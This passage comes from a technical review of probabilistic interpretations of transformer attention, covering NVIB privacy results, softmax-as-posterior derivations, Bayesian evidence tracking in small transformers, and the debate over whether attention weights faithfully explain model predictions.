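Separate experiments show that NVIB can add little when the test data resemble the training data. In *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, El Zein and Henderson (2026) fine-tuned BERT on six standard language tasks. They compared NVIB with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that used dropout and weight decay, a penalty on parameters that move far from their pretrained values.

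| Task | Ordinary | Dropout and weight decay | NVIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 81.2 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 86.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| Inference (RTE) | 65.9 | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 89.0 | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.9 | 91.9 | 91.7 |

The scores are accuracies, except for sentence similarity, which is scored as a correlation multiplied by 100. NVIB does better than dropout and weight decay on one task and slightly worse on five. The comparison puts NVIB at a disadvantage because here the model still samples at test time. El Zein and Henderson wanted the noise for a different purpose, for which these small losses are a good result.

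### Noise that hides private text

Someone who receives a text's embeddings can often reconstruct much of the text, and a transformer makes this easier by producing one vector per token. El Zein and Henderson therefore share a random sample of weights and vectors from the NVIB posterior instead of the embeddings. They also remove the connection that normally carries a layer's input past its attention step, since it would let the original embeddings through. The noise only has to make different texts hard to tell apart, so it doesn't have to be larger where the model is likely to be wrong.

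The learned distributions make this measurable. If Q and Q′ are the distributions for two texts, the Rényi divergence of order r is

D_r(Q ‖ Q′) = 1/(r − 1) × log E_Q[(Q/Q′)^(r−1)].

The Rényi divergence of order r is zero when the samples carry no information about which text they came from, and it approaches the KL divergence as r approaches 1. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it equals r(μ − μ′)² / (2σ²). If r = 1.1 and the means are 1 apart, the divergence is 0.55 for σ = 1 and 0.14 for σ = 2. For whole texts, El Zein and Henderson add up such terms over token positions, plus a term for the counts. The total is an upper bound on the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes.

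Their stricter measure is the largest divergence between any two texts in the test set. For the runs in the table above, it ranged from 0.19 for film reviews to 1.66 for inference. A simpler method, which adds the same learned noise to a single vector for the whole text, had maximum divergences of 1.5 to 2.5.

Stronger penalties increase privacy, but the drop in accuracy varies widely between tasks. For film reviews, raising the loss weights from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the maximum divergence from 0.19 to 0.016 and lowered accuracy only from 91.7% to 90.7%. For question answering, the same change cut the divergence from 0.71 to 0.016, but accuracy fell from 89.2% to 49.5%, which is no better than guessing.

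El Zein and Henderson also convert the divergences into a Bayesian privacy guarantee. With a guarantee of ε, a released sample is at most e^ε times as probable under the actual text as under a random text from the same source, apart from a failure probability that they set to 1 in 100,000. For paraphrases, ε is 10.7, so a sample can be up to about 44,000 times as probable under the actual text.

ε is a poor measure of the embeddings. On the inference task, it is 10.9 for the useful model and 10.4 for one with so much noise that its accuracy is at chance and its maximum divergence is 0.005. Dividing the natural logarithm of 100,000 by r = 1.1 gives 10.5, so nearly all of ε probably comes from the chosen failure probability and order. The divergences are a better basis for comparing models.

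El Zein and Henderson report that NVIB consistently offers a better trade-off than independent Gaussian noise on each token, but their full results include exceptions. On duplicate questions with loss weights of 0.1, independent noise had higher accuracy than NVIB (86.0% versus 83.9%) and a lower maximum divergence (0.09 versus 0.37), although NVIB had the better ε (11.1 versus 13.2).

The maximum over test pairs is also not a guarantee for every text, because a new, unusual text could stand out more than any in the test set. An order of 1.1 is close to 1, so it gives little extra weight to the rare samples that reveal the most. Finding out what these divergences mean in practice would require training an attacker to reconstruct texts from the shared samples and measuring how often it recovers names or other private details.

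## Whether ordinary attention is already Bayesian

Several researchers have tried to find Bayesian inference in unmodified attention, including Fehr and Henderson, who hypothesize that pretrained transformers are implicitly Bayesian. Softmax weights look like probabilities because they are positive and sum to one. If they were posterior probabilities, a user could interpret an ordinary transformer in Bayesian terms without adding noise, priors or new layers.

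The idea that ordinary attention is already Bayesian combines three claims. The first, that attention can be written as inference, can be shown with algebra. The second, that a trained model performs inference, requires evidence from trained models. The third, that the model's attention weights measure its uncertainty, does not follow from either of the first two.

### Averaging over possible connections

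Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention*, treat the connections between positions as latent variables. Each query connects to exactly one key, and all connections are equally likely beforehand. Connecting a query to position j multiplies the joint probability of tokens and connections by exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the attention score. Bayes' rule then gives

p(connection to j | tokens) = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ),

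which is the softmax. Averaging the value vectors over the possible connections gives the usual attention output.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes the softmax from the start. Any positive weights that sum to one are a posterior under a uniform prior if the likelihoods are proportional to them. The derivation also works for an untrained network with random matrices, so it can't show that the scores measure evidence.

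The approach is more useful for comparing designs. A prior that rules out some connections gives sparse attention. If each image patch instead connects to one of a few "slots", the softmax runs over the slots, so they compete for patches. This is the basic step of slot attention, a method for grouping patches into objects. Because the slot vectors are also unknown, Singh and Buckley derive repeated attention steps that maximise an approximate ELBO. The variational inference is therefore in the repeated slot updates, not in a single ordinary attention layer.

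Singh and Buckley also say that hard attention, which samples one connection, always does worse than soft attention, because soft attention sums over the connections exactly. The expected information loss from sampling is the entropy of the weights, which is 0.83 nats in the "river bank" example, out of a maximum of 1.10. But soft attention computes an exact average of value vectors, whereas the latent alignment models average predictions. Singh and Buckley's derivation begins with a sum over predictions but then replaces each prediction with a linear function of one embedding, and that function is not a probability.

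### When the softmax is an exact posterior

A more demanding model also explains where the query comes from. Suppose nature picks one of the keys, all equally likely, and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each component to produce the query q. The posterior probability that key kⱼ was the source is then proportional to

exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

This expands as in Henderson and Fehr's denoising attention, where a special prior was needed to cancel the factor containing the vectors' lengths. If all keys have the same length, that factor is the same for every key and cancels in the normalisation, leaving exp(q · kⱼ / σ²). Setting σ² = √d, where d is the number of components in each key, then gives the softmax weights exactly.

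For example, let d = 4, so σ² = 2, and let the query be (1, 1, 1, 1). The three keys below all have length 2.

| Key | Squared distance from query | Relative likelihood | Posterior | Attention score | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.665 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 4 | 0.368 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 8 | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out the general conditions. The noise must have the same variance, √d, in every direction and for every source. If the keys differ in length, the prior must give longer keys more weight, as in denoising attention.

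The attention output is a posterior mean only if each value vector also equals the average information that its source supplies, and the query does not change that average once the source is known. Under these conditions, the output is the estimate of the supplied information with the lowest expected squared error.

Bayesian averaging and attention both compute weighted averages, with positive weights that sum to one. Chedid argues that this resemblance doesn't make attention weights posterior probabilities. Bayesian inference accumulates evidence about hypotheses, while attention computes scores from learned vectors. A softmax gives a posterior only if each score equals the log prior plus the log likelihood, up to a constant shared by all sources. The training objective rewards scores that help predict the next token, but doesn't require them to have this form.

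Even an exact posterior mean can lead to a wrong prediction, because it may lose information that the prediction needs. In one of Chedid's examples, the correct next-token probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) in one context and (0.1, 0.9) in another, equally common context, but the network represents both with the same vector. The best prediction from that vector is (0.5, 0.5), which has an average loss 0.37 nats per token higher than the correct predictions. An output layer that predicts (0.6, 0.4) adds another 0.02 nats, and improving the output layer can remove only this added loss.

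Chedid's main caveat is that trained attention heads may not compute what the probabilistic model describes. Examining the weights or the predictions alone cannot establish what role a learned representation plays.

### Long inputs

In *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that once each token's embedding includes its position, shuffling the embeddings leaves their joint probability unchanged. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence with this property behaves like independent draws given some latent variable. Zhang and colleagues interpret this variable as the "concept" of the text or image. The posterior over this concept contains everything in the input that is relevant to the prediction.

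They then assume that each value vector is an unknown linear function of its key's features, plus Gaussian noise. With a Gaussian prior on that function, the best prediction for a query is

Vᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(q),

where K compares the keys with one another, k(q) compares them with the query, V contains the value vectors and λ is a positive constant. This has the same form as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. Softmax attention instead divides the entries of k(q) by their sum.

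The two can differ greatly on a short input. Suppose one key occurs ten times and another once, both are equally similar to the query, and their similarity to each other is close to zero. Softmax gives the ten copies together ten times the weight of the other key. With λ = 0.1, the formula above gives them only about 1.09 times the weight, because it discounts repeated information.

Zhang and colleagues prove that both methods approach the same limit, up to a constant, as the input grows. That limit is the average value among tokens whose key equals the query. The proof assumes that tokens within each input are independent and that queries, keys and values have length one. It also assumes that a kernel density estimate converges to the true distribution, which is doubtful for ordinary attention. Such estimates normally converge only if the kernel narrows as data accumulate, but the softmax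 uses a fixed scale, so attention would approach a smoothed version of the average. The analysis covers encoders such as BERT, not models like GPT that generate text from left to right.

### Depth as estimation of a prior

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data and then use it for inference. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (Smart, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a stack of attention layers. Each token is a point drawn from an unknown distribution and then corrupted by Gaussian noise, and the task is to recover the clean points.

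In the first stage, every layer moves each token z a fraction η of the way towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights proportional to

exp(−β‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2).

In the second stage, each original noisy token serves as a query, and attention averages the refined tokens with weights based on the true noise variance σ². This stage uses the same Gaussian model, with the refined tokens as equally likely sources. A skip connection carries the original tokens to this stage.

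According to the theory, about βσ²/2η layers are needed, which is 50 when β = 20, σ² = 0.5 and η = 0.1. If the clean points have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the layers should reduce the total variance from 1.25 to 1 and then stop, because further steps eventually make the tokens collapse together.

Smart and colleagues prove that the final estimates converge to the best possible ones as the number of tokens goes to infinity and the kernel then becomes ever narrower. They verify the theorem's conditions only for Gaussian distributions of clean points. In simulations with two clusters, where they don't verify those conditions, the error also approached the optimum as they added tokens and layers.

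The network has one attention head, the same fixed matrices in every layer, and no feed-forward parts, position information or layer normalisation. Its designers set its parameters by formula instead of training them. Smart and colleagues say they have not shown that trained transformers with several heads work this way.

### A prior over embeddings

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, use attention to define a distribution over the embeddings. Each embedding equals the attention output from earlier positions plus Gaussian noise:

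xₜ = μₜ(x) + εₜ.

The current embedding xₜ also determines the query, so it appears on both sides of the equation. To calculate its probability density, one must account for how the change from noise to embedding stretches or compresses space. With one-dimensional embeddings, this multiplies the density by

|1 − a × Varₜ|,

where Varₜ is the variance of the earlier values under the attention weights and a is the product of the query and key parameters. With a = 0.2, the factor is 0.2 when the variance is 4 and zero when it is 5. Its logarithm then goes to minus infinity, which creates a barrier against such embeddings. In a simulation of 4,000 random sequences with a = 0.2, this condition excluded 613 sequences. With a = −0.2, it excluded none.

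Agarwal and colleagues prove that their model assigns consistent probabilities to texts of different lengths, meaning that summing a text's probability over all possible last tokens gives the probability of the text without its last token. The proof requires each position to ignore later ones and assumes that the factor above is never zero. In an ordinary deep transformer, each layer computes its queries from the previous layer's output, so the factor disappears from the later layers.

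They propose adding the logarithm of the factor to the training objective, and report that this makes models more robust to perturbed inputs without reducing accuracy. This training finds a single most probable set of parameters, not a posterior distribution over them.

The five accounts give the attention weights different roles:

| Account | Unknown quantity | Role of the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
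| Singh and Buckley | Which position each query connects to | Posterior probabilities, by construction |
| Chedid | Which source produced the query | Posterior probabilities, under the Gaussian conditions |
| Zhang and colleagues | A concept behind the whole input | Weights in an estimate of an average value |
| Smart and colleagues | The clean version of each token | Posterior probabilities in the last step, given the refined tokens |
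| Agarwal and colleagues | The embeddings | Part of the formula for the prior's mean |

A single attention weight can't have all these meanings at once, and none of the accounts shows that ordinary training gives attention weights the meaning it describes.

### Small transformers that track evidence

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, looked for Bayesian inference inside trained models. Their data consist of groups of three symbols. One symbol represents a "parent" that is plus or minus with equal probability, and the other two represent "children" that each copy the parent's value with probability p. Each of the three contexts has its own six symbols and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). The symbols in a group appear in random order, so their positions don't reveal which is the parent.

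A model that has seen only the children must infer the parent from them. When p = 0.8, a plus child adds log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the log-odds that the parent is plus, and a minus child subtracts the same amount. The probability of a plus parent is 0.80 after one plus child, 0.94 after two, and 0.50 after one of each.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. For each model, they chose one of three contexts and never trained the model to predict the parent after both children in that context. The model could make this prediction well only by applying what it had learned in the other two contexts. The KL divergence from the exact Bayesian predictions was about ten times higher in these held-out cases than overall, but still far lower than for a random baseline.

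The predictions also reflected how the data were generated. Changing the parent's value shifted a child's predicted probabilities by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60. However, Mohammadpour and Franke kept the version of each model whose validation predictions were closest to the Bayesian ones, which favours Bayesian behaviour but doesn't determine how the network produces it.

Inside the models, the embeddings separated parents from children and plus from minus. The plus and minus symbols were further apart in contexts where the children were more reliable, so the embeddings already reflected the strength of the evidence. Attention then combined the embeddings into a vector with a coordinate for the direction of the evidence about the parent. The final layer normalisation, which rescales the vector, adjusted for the number of symbols the model had seen and turned this coordinate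 into an approximate posterior.

Mohammadpour and Franke also altered these internal representations and report that the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires. This is much stronger evidence of inference than a formula's resemblance to Bayes' rule, though it comes from tiny models and artificial data.

### A posterior that the weights do not show

Mohammadpour and Franke call the mechanism context-invariant, meaning that it performs the same computation in all three contexts. A fixed attention pattern would be enough for the attention step. For example, with p = 0.8, each child's value vector could contain its log-odds, +1.39 or −1.39, and attention could always give the two children equal weight.

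| Children seen | Attention weights | Average log-odds | Times two | Probability of plus parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plus, plus | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| plus, minus | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The model's output is nearly certain in one case and completely uncertain in the other, but the attention weights are the same in both. The posterior depends on the value vectors and the number of children, neither of which appears in an attention map. A model can therefore perform Bayesian inference without any of its attention weights being the posterior.

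The weights can also mislead in the Gaussian model, where they are exact posterior probabilities. Each weight is the probability that its key produced the query, assuming that one of the listed keys did. In the earlier example with three equally long keys, multiplying the query by ten changes the scores to 20, 10 and 0, and raises the weight on the first key from 0.665 to 0.99995. But the squared distance from the query to that key is now 324, while noise with a variance of 2 in each of four components would produce a squared distance of about 8 on average. The weights therefore indicate near certainty about the source even though none of the keys is a plausible one.

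Layer normalisation limits how large a query can become in practice, but a query can still move away from all the keys in a direction that leaves every dot product unchanged. The attention weights then stay the same, however unfamiliar the query is.

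## Whether these distributions make transformers easier to read

A transformer can carry out Bayesian inference that its attention weights don't reveal, so putting a distribution over those weights doesn't automatically explain the model. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model. If a classifier attends to "dreadful" in a bad review but takes its answer from "two stars", an attention map that highlights "dreadful" is plausible but not faithful.

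*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions. Importance scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states the interventions create. Otherwise, the model may behave erratically, in ways that reveal little about how it normally works.

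### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention in classifiers and question-answering models built on bidirectional LSTMs. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction.

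Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word and with the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts, every value was below 0.15. When a simpler encoder that processed each word on its own replaced the LSTM, τ with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect that the LSTM lowers agreement because its state at one position may contain information from the whole text.

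They then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights among positions often made little difference to the output, even when one word had most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes was an exception, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words settle the positive cases.

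Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, drew a milder conclusion from similar experiments. Higher attention weights sometimes corresponded to larger effects on the prediction, but gradients often ranked those effects more accurately.

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that no trained model produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 weights that all feed into one number, so it is unsurprising that another combination gives the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also think attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

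Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Fixing all attention weights to be equal lowered the F1 score on diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706, but on a set of news articles it lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much about a task that the model does almost as well without it. They also trained eight models from different random seeds. The attention weights on diabetes notes varied considerably between seeds for negative cases, so some of the freedom that Jain and Wallace found is ordinary variation between training runs. A distribution over attention weights in one trained transformer does not cover this variation.

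To find alternatives that a real model could produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model with the loss

difference in predictions − λ KL(new weights ‖ original weights).

A larger λ pushes the attention weights further from those of the original model. On IMDb, one such model matched the original's F1 score, and its predicted probabilities differed by 0.014 on average. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. A model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, although these weights were less extreme than the alternatives found separately for each text.

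Their last test supplied fixed attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
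| Second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simpler network more than weights that network learned itself, so they pick out informative words. But a word can be informative about the task without being the reason for the LSTM's prediction, so the test doesn't establish faithfulness. The comparison with the second model is also slightly unfair on the diabetes dataset, because Wiegreffe and Pinter used a λ at which that model's own F1 score had already fallen to 0.690.

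The two papers differ mainly on whether an explanation must be unique. Both give researchers good reason not to treat an attention map as a faithful explanation without further evidence.

### Attention in current language models

The 2019 experiments used a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, whereas a language model has many layers and heads. Recent work on transformers still finds large gaps between attention and influence. Activation patching measures influence by copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another and recording how the output changes. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies this method to a transformer trained on number theory. The position for the prime number 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention. The position for 11 received more attention than all but at most one other position, but its effect was not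 among the ten largest. Attention was still a correct sign that prime positions mattered in general.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that forbid a language model from using a particular word. In the hardest cases, the mention of the word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model went on to use the word and 1.2% when it did not. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

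In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. At a distance of five tokens, attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. Two models showed no significant improvement, one got worse in a test with only two random seeds, and one improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones. They did not check whether attention had also shifted at the longer distances, which makes the null results there hard to interpret.

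They also claim that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their figures at 80 tokens suggest otherwise. Attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, which ranked the correct name above three wrong ones in 10% of trials. It had fallen by 90% in a LLaMA model, which did so in 58.5% of trials, and by 82% in OPT, which did so in 84%. Retrieval was better where attention had fallen less, although three models that differ in many other ways are too few to settle the question.

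Attention becomes more useful when researchers calibrate it against interventions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, delete random parts of a model's input and measure how much less probable its original answer becomes. They then learn a coefficient θ for each head, so that the score of an input passage is

Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to the passage).

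The same coefficients can be used on new inputs without further deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that these scores are about as accurate as those from methods that perform many deletions for every input, even where a plain average over heads is quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to image regions, but takes its attention data only from examples that the model answered correctly. The method may therefore work less well on wrong answers, where users most need an explanation.

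Attention weights in ordinary transformers thus contain information about influence, but a reader needs to know which heads to trust. Researchers should compare a variational method with these calibrated scores as well as with a raw attention map.

### When doubt about attention matters to the answer

An attention head's output is a sum of value vectors weighted by attention. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a token with a very small value vector has little influence on this output even if it receives much of the attention.

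The same separation applies to uncertainty. Suppose a layer attends to two positions with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and outputs the log-odds of "yes". The next table shows the effect of swapping the two weights.

| Values | Log-odds with 0.9, 0.1 | Log-odds with 0.1, 0.9 | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| 2 and −2 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.83 → 0.17 |

With equal values, the swap has no effect. With opposite values, it reverses the answer. In general, as Chedid shows, moving an amount δ of weight from position 2 to position 1 changes the output by

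δ(v₁ − v₂).

If the first weight is random with a standard deviation of 0.3, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.3 × |v₁ − v₂|, which is 0 if the values are equal and 1.2 if they are 2 and −2. A wide distribution over attention weights may therefore have no effect on the prediction, while a narrow one may have a large effect if the value vectors are far apart. Later layers can also cancel or amplify the change.

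The answer can be uncertain even when the attention weights are not. If one position has all the weight and its value is 0, the probability of "yes" is still 0.5. Inferring uncertainty about the answer from a distribution over attention weights therefore requires accounting for the value vectors and the rest of the network.

Latent alignment models avoid part of this problem because they average predictions instead of vectors. In the earlier two-word translation example, the first source word contributes 0.6 × 0.982 = 0.589 to the probability of the correct word, and the second contributes 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.007. A reader can see exactly how much of the probability comes from each position. But a position with most of the weight may still make little difference to the prediction. In one of Chedid's examples, an explanation has a probability of 0.95 and gives the next token a probability of 0.70,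 while its rival gives the same token 0.69, so the prediction barely depends on which explanation is right.

### Four ways to test an explanation

Agreement with human judgement or linguistic structure tests plausibility. Probes also test plausibility, because they show that a layer contains grammatical information, not that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) warns against equating the presence of information with its use, based on a study of vision transformers that count objects.

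A controlled change to the input tests whether the explanation responds to the right thing. For example, one can blur a single word in a scanned sentence and check whether uncertainty rises only at that word. If it does, the method has detected the blur, but the model's answer may not depend on it.

Intervening on the model's internals tests faithfulness. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes four common replacements for an internal vector: its counterpart from another input, an average over many inputs, a vector of zeros, or the vector from a perturbed input. Zeros can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Kadem and Zheng note that redundancy is another difficulty. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, even though removing both would have a serious effect. The effect of an intervention also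 depends on the layer. In the counting experiments, adding one object's activation raised the predicted count from 1 to 2 only in early layers.

Variational methods have an advantage in this kind of test. The model is trained with random draws of its attention weights or embeddings, so a new draw from the same distribution is an intervention it has learned to handle. Ordinary transformers usually have no such interventions available. The advantage is small when the noise is tiny, as in the Bayesian attention modules for visual question answering, because the draws then test only tiny changes.

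The last test is whether an explanation helps a person predict or correct the model. One could show some participants an attention map with its uncertainty, show others only the input and the answer, and ask both groups to predict what the model will do after a specific edit. A map that looks sensible could make people's predictions worse if it gives them false confidence.

The table shows how the main cases do on the first three tests. No study has reported testing whether any of the methods in it helps people predict or correct the model.

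| Method | Agreement with people or structure | Change to the input | Change to the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent word alignment | Mixed, few sentences | No test | No test |
| Bayesian attention modules and belief networks | No test | No test of the weights | No test |
| Predicted attention noise for patient records | Passed, 20 people | Noise levels not reported | No test |
| *UAT-LITE* | Failed on hand-picked phrases | Failed when embeddings changed scale | No test |
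| Random-feature Gaussian process attention | No test | Passed, one image | No test |
| Noise on visual tokens | Weak agreement with object locations | No test | No test |
| Gaussian autoencoder with regularly spaced vectors | No test | No test | Passed with every second vector, failed with every fourth |
| NVIB on characters | Passed, lenient score | No test of the attention maps | No test |
| Ordinary attention in small transformers | Matched the known structure of the data | Passed | Passed |

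Most of the favourable results concern plausibility, including the clinicians' judgements on patient records and the word-like groups in NVIB's attention maps. Neither of these shows what the model's output depended on, and the Gaussian process's patch-noise test doesn't either. The table leaves out the layer-by-layer variance shares in *UAT-LITE*, which show how much of the variance comes from each layer but don't explain the model's answer.

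Fehr's noise experiment with regularly spaced vectors comes closest to an intervention test of a variational transformer, but it tests whether a vector's position indicates its role, not whether attention does. The strongest result in the table comes from a transformer with no variational layer, which suggests that the choice of test has mattered more than the model.

### Fewer things to inspect

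These methods can still make attention maps easier to read. An ordinary attention map for 100 characters has 10,000 weights per head. The last NVIB layer in the character model kept about 35% of its vectors, leaving about 3,500 weights to inspect. A count of exactly zero also guarantees more than a small softmax weight, which might still matter if the value vector is large. Jain and Wallace make a similar point in favour of hard, sparse attention, where the selected inputs are responsible for the output by construction.

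The guarantee applies to the vector but not to the word it came from, because a skip connection or a surviving vector may still carry the word's information. Fehr's noise experiment suggests that stronger compression can also make a vector stop corresponding to its place in the text, so the remaining vectors may be fewer but harder to interpret.

Sparsity also helps researchers form hypotheses. If a layer keeps only five vectors, a researcher can replace each vector and each pair of vectors in 15 runs, compared with 5,050 runs for 100 vectors. Needing fewer runs helps even if the attention map is misleading, because the replacements would expose the error.

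### A feasible experiment

No published study appears to use interventions to test whether variational attention weights explain a transformer's answers. No study seems to compare these weights with sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis on the same model either, though the literature is large and one could exist. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Circuit analysis uses interventions to trace which heads and other components produce a particular behaviour.

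Mohammadpour and Franke's small transformers would be an easy place to start, because the correct posterior is known. To locate the effect of attention, they ran a model on two inputs that should lead to different predictions and copied the output of one or both attention layers from one run into the other. Each model had a layer with sparse attention and a layer with diffuse attention. Copying both layers' outputs transferred no more of the distinction between the inputs than copying the sparse layer's output alone. The skip connection, which attention maps don't show, accounted for 0.469 of the distinction by itself.

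A researcher could train versions of this model with ordinary attention, belief-network attention and NVIB, using the same data and number of steps and several random seeds. For each position, the researcher would use the explanation to predict how much the answer changes when a value vector from another input replaces the original. The simplest prediction is the attention weight times the distance between the two value vectors. Faithfulness would be measured by the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use for deletions. Calibrated attention from the ordinary model would be the baseline.

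The uncertainty needs a separate test, in which the researcher repeatedly redraws one head's attention weights, keeps all other random draws fixed and records how much the answer varies. If the spread reflects doubt about the answer, it should be larger when the two children disagree about the parent than when they agree. If the spread is the same in both cases, it only measures the answer's sensitivity to noise.

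Researchers could compare the character model with NVIB to its ordinary counterpart on real text, provided that both train for equally long. They could use a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the ordinary model's last encoder layer. They would then count how many of these features, and how many of the surviving NVIB vectors, must be patched to transfer 80% of the difference between two outputs. Volunteers could use either list to predict the effect of deleting a word. There would be a strong case that NVIB is more interpretable if its list were shorter and the volunteers' predictions from it were at least as accurate.
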